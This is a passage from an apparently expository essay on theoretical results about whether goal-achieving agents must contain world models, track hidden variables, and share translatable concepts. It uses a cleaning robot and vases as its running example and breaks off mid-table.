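The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, so it doesn't cover deaths or any other permanent loss, which people often care about most. This assumption is why the vase example needed a cupboard of replacements. Without them, the robot could never return to a room with a whole vase after the first breakage, and the goal of 25 attempts would make no sense. A goal that needs only one breakage, like the one about the slow method, might extend the result to some permanent losses, but the published proof doesn't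 cover them.

### From single probabilities to plans

A plan depends on the whole distribution over next states, and small errors in the individual probabilities can add up. Suppose an action leads to each of 20 states with probability 0.05. For the same depth and failure rate, the bound allows an error of about 0.044 in each probability. If a model puts half of them too high and half too low by that amount, its total variation distance from the truth is about 0.44. The regret bound for planning with an inaccurate model is then about 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1 after a single step, so it guarantees very little.

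The robot's answers contain somewhat more information than the bound does. With 25 attempts, they would place each of the 20 probabilities between about 0.027 and 0.067. A model that fits all the answers could still be about 0.19 away from the truth, and the regret bound would exceed 1 by the third step.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned an explicit model from random exploration and planned with it, while the procedure used only the agents' choices. For each amount of experience, the researchers trained ten agents on different random data and averaged the results. The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities.

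| Goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure nevertheless recovered fairly accurate models from the agents with the most experience. This is encouraging, because real agents are also likely to fail completely at some goals. Using deeper goals made the recovered models more accurate up to a point, after which the agent's ignorance limited their accuracy.

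The average error of 0.031 is small partly because it is taken over all 20 possible next states, at least 15 of which have a probability of zero. The errors for one state and action add up to about 0.62, which corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.31. The experiment also doesn't test whether agents without an explicit model develop one, because every agent had one built in.

### Agents with one-step goals

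Richens and colleagues prove that the theorem needs goals with more than one sub-goal. If an agent is perfect at every goal of the form "be in one of these states after your next action", its choices still place no limit on any single transition probability. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were. So for any policy, any transition and any number between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which the policy is perfect and the transition has that probability.

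In the cleaning example, a robot that must leave the room clean in one step only has to know that the fast method is at least as good as the slow one. It would make the same choice whether the success rates were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. An agent needs the actual probabilities only when it has to compare combinations of events, such as one breakage against three failures to clean.

### How much one reward can reveal

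Most agents in reinforcement learning maximize a single reward and don't take arbitrary goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much the best policy for one reward reveals about an environment. In their notation $n$ is the number of states, no longer the goal depth, and $m$ is the number of actions. An observer starts with no idea of the transition probabilities and treats all possible values as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state, this gives the observer exactly

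$$n \log_2 m \ \text{bits}$$

of information about the environment.

All policies that assign one action to each state are optimal in equally large shares of the possible environments. If one policy is optimal in an environment, swapping the effects of its action and another policy's action in every state where they differ makes the other policy optimal. This swap matches each environment where the first policy is optimal with exactly one where the second is. With $m$ actions and $n$ states, there are $m^n$ of these policies, and ties between them are negligibly rare, so learning which one is optimal narrows down the possible environments by a factor of $m^n$.

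For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. Writing down the environment's 1,900 free transition probabilities to two decimal places would take over 12,000 bits, so optimal behaviour for one reward reveals only a tiny part of the environment. The amount is the same for every reward. A robot rewarded for clean rooms and one rewarded for unbroken vases would reveal equally many bits, so we can't tell from the number of bits which robot's behaviour depends on the risk to vases.

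The result holds for several ways of adding up rewards over time, and for any prior that treats the actions symmetrically. It applies only to optimal, deterministic, memoryless policies in environments the agent sees fully. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a nearly optimal policy reveals.

### Certifying one transition at a time

An agent that is good at some goals is a more realistic case than one that is good at every possible goal or only at earning one reward. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no imperfect agent can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on goals of every depth. If an agent achieves 96 per cent of the best success rate on one goal, it achieves less than half of the best rate on a goal that requires doing the same thing 17 times in a row, and less than a tenth on one that requires 57 repetitions. The argument covers agents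 without memory and assumes that they handle each repetition as they handled the original goal. It is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which needs a low failure rate only up to a limited depth. Keeping a fixed failure rate at ever greater depths would give an arbitrarily accurate model, but the argument implies that an agent without memory can't do this unless it is perfect.

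Lu and colleagues therefore test transitions one by one. Their either-or goals ask for exactly $r$ occurrences of an outcome in $N$ attempts or exactly $r+1$. The larger number is the better choice whenever the outcome's probability exceeds $(r+1)/(N+1)$, so each answer compares the probability with one point on an evenly spaced scale. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most $\delta$, the error in the estimate is at most

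$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

With 25 attempts and a failure rate of 0.04, the two bounds compare as follows.

| True probability | Error bound, Richens and colleagues | Error bound, Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.032 |
| 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

The new bound is about three times better for common events but no better for an event with a probability of 0.01. Its accuracy depends mainly on the spacing of the scale, which can't be much finer than 1 in 26 with 25 attempts.

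The bound applies only to transitions that pass a test, and the test requires the auditor to know the transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it. That requirement is reasonable in a simulator or where there are plenty of records, but it makes the bound less helpful to an owner who wants to learn from the robot how often vases break. Lu and colleagues tested agents that had learned from 4,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For a failure rate of 0.05, about 36 per cent of the transitions passed when the goal-length parameter was 25, and 13 per cent when it was 400. They sampled only transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so the figures don't cover rare events.

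Their demonstration in a maze with 625 positions shows how uneven an agent's knowledge can be. The agent took a nearly optimal route when they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, but it behaved erratically and often went in circles when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test.

Outside the certified parts, an agent's behaviour is a poor guide to the dynamics. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a wrong model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be good. Suppose the robot accepts the goal of keeping vases whole and then uses the fast method. An observer who assumes the robot is competent will infer that the fast method is gentle, but the robot may have planned badly.

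### What follows for a human goal

Suppose the owner's goal depends only on states the robot can see, including whether each vase is whole, and the robot has a low failure rate on every goal about those states up to a great depth. Its policy then determines accurate transition probabilities for vases as well as for dirt. The recovered model can express the owner's goal without translation, because the engineer's questions already refer to whole and broken vases. If the probabilities are accurate enough, the model is also sufficient for planning. In this case, success forces the model to be compatible with the owner's goal, whatever is going on inside the robot.

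The required goal depth can be very large. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each action has 20 equally likely outcomes, and the owner wants a regret of at most 0.1. The total variation error at each step must then be at most 0.005. With a failure rate of 0.04, Richens and colleagues' bound guarantees this only for goals with about 400,000 sub-goals. Sharper proofs could probably reduce that number a great deal, and actions with fewer possible outcomes require fewer sub-goals.

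The choice of states matters even more than the depth. If the engineers give the robot only goals about dirt, the relevant environment has two states, dirty and clean, and the theorem guarantees an accurate model of only those two. It guarantees knowledge of vases only if the engineers also include goals about vases. The theorem also requires the robot to observe everything that matters, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses that case.

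The theorem also doesn't show that the robot plans with the recovered model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the information is present in the policy, not how the agent uses it or what it knows in any deeper sense. Even a lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history would yield the same model. A trained network might also use one part of its circuitry for the engineer's either-or goals and another for its daily cleaning.

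The same procedure can recover the agent's own model, whether or not that model is true. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to some model, the procedure returns that model with the same error bound. But this assumes that a single model lies behind all the agent's choices, and an owner would want to find out whether that is so.

The recovered model could be useful even if the robot never uses it. Richens and colleagues suggest that engineers could extract such models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe, since the models become more accurate as agents become more capable. An owner could also give the model to a separate planner that pursues the owner's goal. Both uses would help most with common outcomes. For rare accidents, the engineers would need goals that target those accidents, or records of how often they happen.

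## When success forces an agent to track hidden variables

Richens and colleagues left open what a robot must learn about states it cannot see. Much of what people care about is hidden in this way, such as a crack in a vase that no camera shows. Several results from 2026 show that success can require an agent to track hidden variables, provided they make enough difference to its tasks.

### When different states look alike

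Suppose a knock to the table leaves a crack in the vase that is too fine for the robot's camera to see. The fast method breaks a cracked vase with probability 0.8 and a sound one with probability 0.2. Half the vases have cracks, so the overall risk is 0.5, as before.

An engineer now asks the robot the same either-or questions about 25 uses of the fast method, each on a new vase. The robot's best answers depend only on the overall risk. They would be the same in a house where all vases are alike and each breaks half the time, so they can't reveal the figures 0.8 and 0.2, or even that there are two kinds of vase. According to Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know*, the proof for visible states fails when some states are hidden because the chance of success at a goal becomes a mixture over all the hidden states that fit the observation, and different hidden dynamics can produce the same mixture.

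*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, uses the term *state aliasing* for an agent's failure to distinguish situations that look alike. The observations may lack the information, the model may have compressed it away, or the agent may have combined its past observations badly. An agent with a good memory can avoid the last problem. If a vase survives one use of the fast method, the chance that it has a crack falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the risk at the next use falls to 0.32. A robot whose motion sensor registered a knock this morning has even better evidence. By the afternoon the vase looks the same whether or not it was knocked, so the robot has to remember the knock to take it into account.

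### Bets on future observations

Nayebi works with predictions of what the agent will observe instead of hidden states. A *test* is a fixed series of actions together with a set of observations that count as a hit, such as "use the fast method once and then see broken pieces". The robot bets for or against a hit, then carries out the actions regardless of its bet. It succeeds if the bet was right.

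Let $p$ be the probability of a hit, given everything the robot has observed, and let the *margin* $m$ be the distance between $p$ and one half. The better bet succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12 - m$. If the robot makes the worse bet with probability $w$, it succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + m - 2mw$. Its regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, is therefore

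$$\frac{2mw}{\tfrac12 + m} = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

At a margin of 0.3, a robot that always bets the wrong way succeeds 20 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent, for a regret of 0.75. Wrong bets cause almost no regret when the margin is near zero.

Low regret thus limits how often an agent can bet the wrong way when the evidence is clear. Suppose an agent's average regret is 0.03 and half of its bets have a margin of at least 0.3. It chooses wrongly on at most $0.03/(0.5 \times 0.75)$, or 8 per cent, of those bets. This bound requires only low average regret, whereas Richens and colleagues assume a low failure rate on every goal. It also applies to agents that randomise their choices.

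The tests must include enough clear cases of both outcomes. If vases nearly always survived, a robot that always bet on survival would have low regret without knowing anything about cracks.

### What memory has to keep

In Nayebi's theorem, an agent's *memory* is whatever it retains of its history, and the agent's bets can depend on the history only through this memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but only one includes a knock. If the robot's memory is the same after both, the robot must bet on a breakage with the same probability $b$ in both cases. It then bets wrongly with probability $1-b$ after a knock and $b$ without one. These average to one half whatever $b$ is, so tossing a coin is no better than always making the same bet.

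If the right bets are opposite and both have a margin of at least $g$, the average regret over the two histories is at least $c/2$, where

$$c = \frac{4g}{1+2g}.$$

Suppose an evaluator draws a pair of such histories and a test at random, and let $q$ be the probability that the memory merges the two histories and the test calls for opposite bets. The agent's average regret is then at least $qc/2$.

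In the vase example the margin is 0.3, so $c = 0.75$. If such cases have a weight of $q = 0.2$, a robot that merges them has a regret of at least 0.075. Any robot with a lower regret must keep the distinction in at least some of the cases. If the weight is only 0.001, the threshold drops to 0.000375, and a robot with a regret of 0.01 can ignore knocks altogether.

The weight $q$ reflects how many of the evaluator's tests depend on whether a vase is cracked, not the share of rooms with a cracked vase. Even if every vase in the house were cracked, $q$ would be tiny if hardly any tests depended on the cracks.

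### Concerns that seldom affect the agent's tasks

Nayebi does not apply the memory theorem to human goals, so what follows is an inference. Suppose the owner wants to know about cracks because a restorer can mend a cracked vase but not a shattered one. The robot's makers test it almost entirely on dirt and give cracks a weight of 0.001. A robot with 1 per cent regret is excellent by the makers' standard, but it may have forgotten every knock. With that regret, it could merge cases with a total weight of up to $2 \times 0.01/0.75$, or about 0.027, which is enough to cover 26 separate concerns of this size.

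Such a robot may still remember knocks, either because doing so has no downside or because cracks affect something that the cleaning tests measure. But an owner who wants a guarantee has to rely on the weight that the tests give to crack cases. To provide that guarantee, the makers could make crack cases about 27 times as common in the tests, or reduce the robot's regret by the same factor. Changing the tests is probably much easier, but only if somebody has told the makers that cracks matter. The formula reflects how much cracks matter to the owner only if the makers use that information to choose the tests.

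If two histories lead to the same probabilities for every possible test, no success standard based on future observations can force an agent to distinguish them. Suppose a person hopes that a missing friend is happy but will never find out. If no observation available to the AI depends on the friend's happiness either, the person's concern has no weight under such a standard.

Testing also cannot answer some questions of blame. Suppose that each cleaning method breaks half of the vases, depending on hidden conditions that vary from moment to moment. In one house, any vase that breaks under the fast method would also have broken under the slow one. In another, it would have survived the slow one. When the fast method breaks a vase, the owner may want to know whether the robot's haste was to blame, which is true only in the second house. But the two methods have the same success rates in both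 houses, and the robot can use only one method at a time, so no test can tell the houses apart. Nayebi's paper uses a similar construction to prove that even perfect knowledge of what each action leads to does not determine what would have happened under a different action.

Nayebi states the general principle that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

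### From bets to probabilities

Even for distinctions that the tests do cover, a bet shows only whether the agent's probability is above or below one half. Perfect answers to every possible test may reveal no more than that. Suppose a vase in a closed box is whole with probability $r$, where $r$ is greater than one half. Whatever the robot does next opens the box, and after that nothing changes, so the robot will see either a whole vase for ever or a broken vase for ever. On any test, it should bet on a hit if "whole for ever" counts as one, and against a hit otherwise. That rule is the same for $r = 0.51$ and $r = 0.99$, although the difference would matter to someone about to give the vase as a present.

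This is the same threshold problem as with Alice's umbrella. Her decision had a threshold of two fifths, and a simple bet has a threshold of one half. Nayebi recovers a probability by varying the threshold. The agent chooses between betting on a hit and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. A robot that expects a breakage with probability 0.8 should prefer the breakage bet to the eight lotteries with chances up to 0.75. The estimated probability is the share of lotteries the robot turns down, which is 8 out of 10.

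If $K$ is the number of lotteries and $\bar\delta$ the average regret, the mean squared error of these estimates is at most

$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, the bound is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.15. Adding more lotteries would hardly help, because the regret alone allows an error of 0.14. The bound also applies to an average over all tests, so estimates for tests with a weight of 0.001 could be completely wrong without violating it.

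The procedure recovers a list of predictions, which Nayebi calls the *predictive state*. This list need not contain a variable for cracks, since a robot could predict breakages perfectly from its record of knocks without representing any crack. With further assumptions, including that a finite set of tests linearly determines all the others, the same method also recovers how the predictions change with each new observation.

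### Other routes to the hidden state

Three other results from 2026 extend the recovery of world models to agents that only partly observe their environment. Their assumptions differ in ways that matter to an owner. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the either-or goals of the original theorem. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, a workshop paper by Goyal and Yadav, lets the experimenter restart the environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that face an unknown version of a familiar environment.

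| Result | What the agent must do well at | Required performance | What success forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Capable Agents Must Know* | Bets on future observations | Low average regret | Memory of distinctions that reverse clear bets |
| Cifuentes | Goals about the true hidden states | Failure rate below one half on every goal up to a set depth | Knowledge of transition probabilities between hidden states |
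| Goyal and Yadav | A rich class of goals, with resets | Optimal | A predictive model of observations |
| Yamin and colleagues | Goals about visible states, under hidden fixed conditions | Nearly optimal for every goal and condition | Memory of conditions that change the best action |

The limit of one half in Cifuentes's theorem exists because agents can randomize. A robot that presses the red or the green button at random achieves at least half of the best success rate on the either-or goals without knowing anything. Below that limit, a randomizing robot's choices reveal the transition probabilities, though less precisely than a deterministic robot's. For 25 attempts, a failure rate of 0.04 and a true probability of 0.5, the error bound is 0.18 for a randomizing robot and 0.10 for a deterministic one.

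The same bound holds even when the robot can't see the states. Suppose the red-or-green question is about 25 uses of the fast method on cracked vases. The robot can't tell which vases are cracked, but with no time limit and enough new vases, it can act at random until it has happened to use the fast method on 25 cracked ones. Its only real decision is which button to press, and that depends on the figure of 0.8. So it must know how cracked vases behave in general, but it never needs to remember whether a particular vase has been knocked. Nayebi's theorem, by contrast, shows that the robot must remember the knock, but the theorem doesn't reveal the hidden dynamics.

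Whoever scores these goals must be able to see the cracks. Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent may achieve such a goal without realizing it, and that a time penalty might make the theorem false. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing anything about that world. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions would still be recoverable from such goals. The theorem does suggest a way to force a robot to know something about hidden states that its makers can measure in a laboratory but the robot can't see at work.

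To estimate a probability, an experimenter needs to repeat the same test after the same history, but using the fast method on a vase changes the situation. Goyal and Yadav therefore use resets to recreate the history. They show that it's enough to return the agent to approximately the same beliefs, which adds a small error and greatly reduces the number of trials. Such resets are possible in a simulator but not in a family home. The theorem also requires an optimal agent.

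Yamin and colleagues study a setting closer to that of a robot arriving in a new house. Some hidden condition stays fixed, such as whether the household's vases are fragile, and the robot has to work it out from experience. If an agent reaches the same visible state under two conditions but needs a different action in each, it can be nearly optimal under both only if its memory on reaching that state differs between them. For example, suppose the agent reaches the state with probability 0.9, discounting reduces rewards there to 0.9 of their value, and the right action is worth 0.5 more than any wrong one. If the agent falls short of the optimum by 0.04 under each condition, its memory distributions under the two conditions must differ by at least 0.80 in total variation.

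This standard applies to each condition separately, so a kind of house that makes up one in a thousand houses counts as much as any other. In that respect, it protects rare concerns better than an average does. But if one action is good enough under both conditions, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent must track which condition holds. For example, a robot that always uses the slow method, which breaks no vases, doesn't need to know whether they are fragile.

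Yamin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small maze in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether to go to the upper or the lower end, but in some runs the up and down controls are swapped, and nobody tells it which. An agent without memory succeeded 19 per cent of the time, worse than the 50 per cent it could have got by guessing. Agents with some form of memory succeeded 75 to 88 per cent of the time. When those agents returned to the fork after trying one arm, a simple classifier applied to their internal activity could detect whether the controls were swapped with at least 97 per cent accuracy.

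When the agents first reached the fork, however, the classifier did no better than chance, because the corridor gives no evidence about the controls. The theorem compares the agent with one that knows the controls, turns the right way at once and never comes back. Strictly, no agent in this maze can meet the theorem's condition unless someone tells it about the controls, so the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests the theorem.

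An agent's memory can also distinguish two conditions without modelling them. To guarantee that someone could decode the local dynamics from memory, Yamin and colleagues add goals whose values are predictions of the next state, and assume that the memory is sufficient to estimate those values. The added goals again test something the original tasks did not.

### When two memories must match

If success on a set of tests determines what an agent has to remember, two agents that succeed on the same tests might have to remember the same things. A corollary in Nayebi's paper gives conditions under which they do. For each history, label every test "bet for", "bet against" or "too close to call", where the last label covers all margins below $g$. The full list of labels is the history's profile. The corollary assumes that:

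- both agents' regret on the same histories and tests tends to zero;
- neither agent keeps surplus distinctions, so histories with the same profile lead to the same memory;
- any two histories with different profiles call for opposite clear bets on at least one test.

Under these assumptions, the profile determines each agent's memory, because there are no surplus distinctions. The memory also determines the profile, because regret vanishes and every difference in profile shows up in some clear bet. The two agents' memories are therefore relabelled copies of the same list of profiles, at least for histories that the evaluation covers.

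If a person's memory matched an AI's, someone could translate between what the two remember. But neither has the vanishing regret that the premises require, and with 1 per cent regret they could each overlook different rare distinctions.

People also keep many surplus distinctions. The owner remembers that one of the vases was a gift from a grandmother, which may not change any bet about cleaning. Surplus distinctions in the AI's memory would do less harm. The two halves of the proof imply that if the AI's regret vanishes and the person keeps no surplus distinctions, the AI's memory determines the person's, whatever else the AI remembers. Unfortunately, a person's surplus distinctions may be exactly the ones they value.

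The third premise excludes differences of degree. If the risk of breakage is 0.8 after a hard knock and 0.5 after a light one, the profiles differ, but no bet on breakage is clearly right in one case and clearly wrong in the other. The first two premises can also conflict. Two histories with risks of 0.6 and 0.4 are both too close to call at a margin of 0.3, so an agent without surplus distinctions merges them if their profiles agree on all other tests. It then has to bet the same way in both cases, so its regret can't vanish if the evaluation includes such pairs.

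The premise of shared tests is the hardest to defend. A test consists of particular actions and observations, and a robot with wheels and a motion sensor can't run the same tests as a person with hands and eyes. Even among tests that both could run, the robot's makers choose what it has to predict, while a person has to predict quite different things, such as whether a guest will notice the crack. The corollary also assumes that both memories summarize the same history, but the owner may have lived in the house for thirty years before the robot arrived.

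Nayebi sees some support for convergence in studies of artificial networks whose internal activity resembles that of brain areas for vision, hearing and language. The resemblance grows as the networks' tasks become more general. Shared demands would produce this pattern. But most people need these abilities, so the resemblance is little evidence about distinctions that matter to one household.

Makers could come closer to satisfying the premises by adding the owner's questions to the robot's tests, such as whether the owner will find a vase damaged that evening. That could force the robot to remember knocks. It would not show where in the robot's memory the knocks are, because the corollary proves only that a relabelling exists, which could be arbitrarily complicated.

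## When concepts can be translated between two world models

Two models can make identical predictions but differ internally. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this argument about languages and scientific theories. If a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language call out "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the word could mean "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit", and Quine held that nothing the speakers say or do would settle which. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) describes this *indeterminacy of translation* as the lack of a unique way to choose predicates for a sequence of observations.

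For example, suppose Alice thinks that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bob thinks the results come from an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". Each flip draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same kind. Both models give any particular sequence of $n$ flips with $k$ heads the probability $k!(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, so no series of flips can favour one model over the other. But Alice's hidden variable, the bias, never changes, while Bob's, the contents of the urn, changes with every flip. If Alice wants the coin's bias to be close to one half, it isn't obvious what she wants in Bob's terms, because his model has no bias.

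In practice, people share concepts fairly easily. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. The paper proves conditions under which one agent can be certain that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model.

### Natural latents

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of what the agents observe, such as photographs of a room from two sides. Alice's model explains them with a latent variable $\Lambda^A$, and Bob's with a latent variable $\Lambda^B$. The theorem has two premises:

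- *Agreement on observables*: both models give $X_1$ and $X_2$ the same joint distribution.
- *Mediation*: in each model, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latent, so the latent accounts for everything that one part reveals about the other.

Under these premises, Alice can be sure that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whatever latent Bob uses, exactly when her latent also satisfies a third condition:

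- *Redundancy*: either part alone determines the latent, so $\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a *natural latent*.

Redundancy is enough because the models agree on the observables, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal in Bob's model too. Given any value of Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$, mediation makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are also independent. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, since otherwise one would carry information about the other. Each value of $\Lambda^B$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda^A$.

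Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent. That choice satisfies mediation, since someone who knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. Alice's guarantee must cover this case, so $\Lambda^A$ must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so $\Lambda^A$ must be a function of $X_2$ too.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Even a small region contains so many molecules that one can estimate the temperature very precisely from their motion, which gives redundancy. Mediation holds because molecular chaos makes the details of well-separated regions nearly independent once the temperature is fixed. Any other model that explains why thermometers in different corners agree must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even if it has no variable called temperature.

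The proof of sufficiency does not use the assumption that Alice's latent mediates between the observations, meaning that it explains everything they share. This helps with human goals, because few everyday concepts do that. Photographs of a vase from two sides both show whether it is whole, but they also share its colour and the light in the room. "Whole" is therefore not a natural latent of the two photographs, but it is still a function of any latent that does mediate between them.

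### How much error the theorem allows

Real concepts satisfy these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by the *conditional entropy* $H(Y \mid X)$, the average number of bits that someone who knows $X$ still lacks about $Y$. The result of a fair coin flip is worth one bit. Suppose that $X_1$ leaves at most $\epsilon_1$ bits of Alice's latent open and $X_2$ at most $\epsilon_2$, and that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits of information given Bob's latent. Then

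$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \;\le\; I(\Lambda^A; X_1 \mid \Lambda^B) + \epsilon_1 \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{med}} + \epsilon_2 + \epsilon_1,$$

where $I$ is the information that two variables share. The first step divides Alice's latent into what $X_1$ could still reveal about it and what $X_1$ leaves open. For the second, $X_1$ can reveal something about her latent only through what it shares with $X_2$, or through the little that $X_2$ leaves open.

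In the paper's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, so $\epsilon_1 = 0$, while the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median. The bias therefore determines the median to within 0.058 bits. If both batches are allowed the same error, the bound is about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 6 per cent of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, because their median is almost equally likely to be heads or tails.

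The result also applies to Bob's urn. The numbers of balls after the first batch mediate between the two batches, because they contain everything about the first that matters for the second. They also determine the first median exactly. So "this coin favours heads" has a counterpart in Bob's model, even though the bias doesn't. The result doesn't guarantee a counterpart for the exact bias, because it can be estimated from 1,000 flips only to within a few hundredths.

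An average error in bits can hide a complete failure on rare events. If a vase is broken in one room in a thousand, learning whether it is broken provides only 0.011 bits of information on average. For any event that happens less than about once in 150 cases, this average is below 0.058 bits, so a translation that left out the event could still meet the bound in the coin example. Average regret and average prediction error can hide the same kind of failure.

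A weaker form of redundancy requires only that once someone knows one part, the other adds almost nothing about the latent. A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives the example of a mirror that fogs and skin that gets goose pimples at about the same temperature. Neither reveals the exact temperature, but once someone knows one, the other adds almost no information about it. The proof in that post was invalid. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that whenever a latent of this weaker kind exists, so does one that each part nearly determines. In the example, the second latent would be whether the temperature is on the side of the threshold where the mirror fogs.

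The new latent's total error can be up to 1,771 times the original one's. Readers have since cut this factor to 96 and proved that it can't fall below 1.948. Even with a factor of 96, guaranteeing a total error of at most 0.1 bits requires an original error of about 0.001 bits. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the new latent. Someone who cares about the exact temperature gets only the coarse version.

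### Whether human concerns meet the premises

The dirt-only robot doesn't agree with its owner on the observables, because it makes no prediction about what a photograph of a vase will show, and the theorem can't make up for that missing prediction. But the proof of sufficiency doesn't need strict agreement. It needs only that the two parts always give the same answer about Alice's concept in Bob's model too. A robot that expects vases to break more often than its owner does can still meet this condition, so the AI can know more than the person.

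The agents must also divide the world into parts in the same way. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes this as agreeing that certain variables exist, whether or not anyone can observe them directly. As with Nayebi's shared tests, a robot and a person may have few such variables in common. Adragna objects that it is unclear which concepts an AI would learn, because all dogs share a natural latent, but so do the dogs in every subset, such as the three-legged grey ones. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to favour natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how its parts are related. This is plausible, but it doesn't show which parts a system will model.

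Redundancy is often the hardest condition to meet. In the earlier example, half the vases have an invisible crack, which raises the risk of breakage from 0.2 to 0.8. If one part is the motion sensor's record and the other is the result of the next cleaning, that result leaves 0.72 of the one bit of uncertainty about the crack, so the theorem guarantees very little. A cracked vase sounds dull when tapped, so the parts could instead be a tap in the morning and a tap in the evening. If the sound of each tap correctly indicates whether the vase is cracked 99 per cent of the time, each tap leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty, and any latent that fully explains why the two taps agree determines the crack to within 0.16 bits. However, the robot would have to model the sound of tapped vases, which cleaning tasks don't require.

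In Demski's earlier example, whether depression passes the test depends on the choice of parts. Individual symptoms fail because neither poor sleep nor low mood alone reveals depression. Suppose the parts are instead full records of someone's symptoms from this month and next month. A lasting depression shows up in both. In a model where symptoms reinforce one another and no underlying condition exists, the symptoms at the end of the first month may be all that connects the two records. If so, those symptoms determine whether the person is depressed, and an AI with only that model could still express the goal of ending depression. But it would have translated only the lasting pattern of symptoms, and people may have meant something more by depression.

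Concepts that depend on private experience are harder to translate. Suppose the owner silently promised a dying grandmother to look after the vase. If the promise survives only in the owner's memory, and that memory is a single part, redundancy fails. We could treat the owner's memory on Monday and on Tuesday as the two parts, since both contain the promise. But the theorem would then apply only to a robot that can explain how the two memories are related, and hardly any tasks require that.

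A robot can much more easily model what the owner says on two occasions, but a latent that explains why the statements match might represent a real promise or a consistent lie. This is similar to Wentworth's case of the AI that learns about news reports of a genocide instead of the genocide itself. If an experience left no lasting trace, no choice of parts would guarantee that the concept could be translated, though the AI might still happen to have a variable for it.

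Even when all its premises hold, the theorem proves only that a function exists. The owner's concept can be expressible even when no translation is available, as with a robot's raw camera recordings. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Linear fits to human feedback and De Blanc's map are two ways to search for such a function.

### Condensation

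Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) has a similar aim but deals with a whole system of concepts at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions together, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched. Duplicated and irrelevant information both add to that amount, so the best system puts shared information in shared notebooks.

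*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin selects a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then equally likely to be either of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog" for animals. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to fetch under three filing systems.

| Filing system | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
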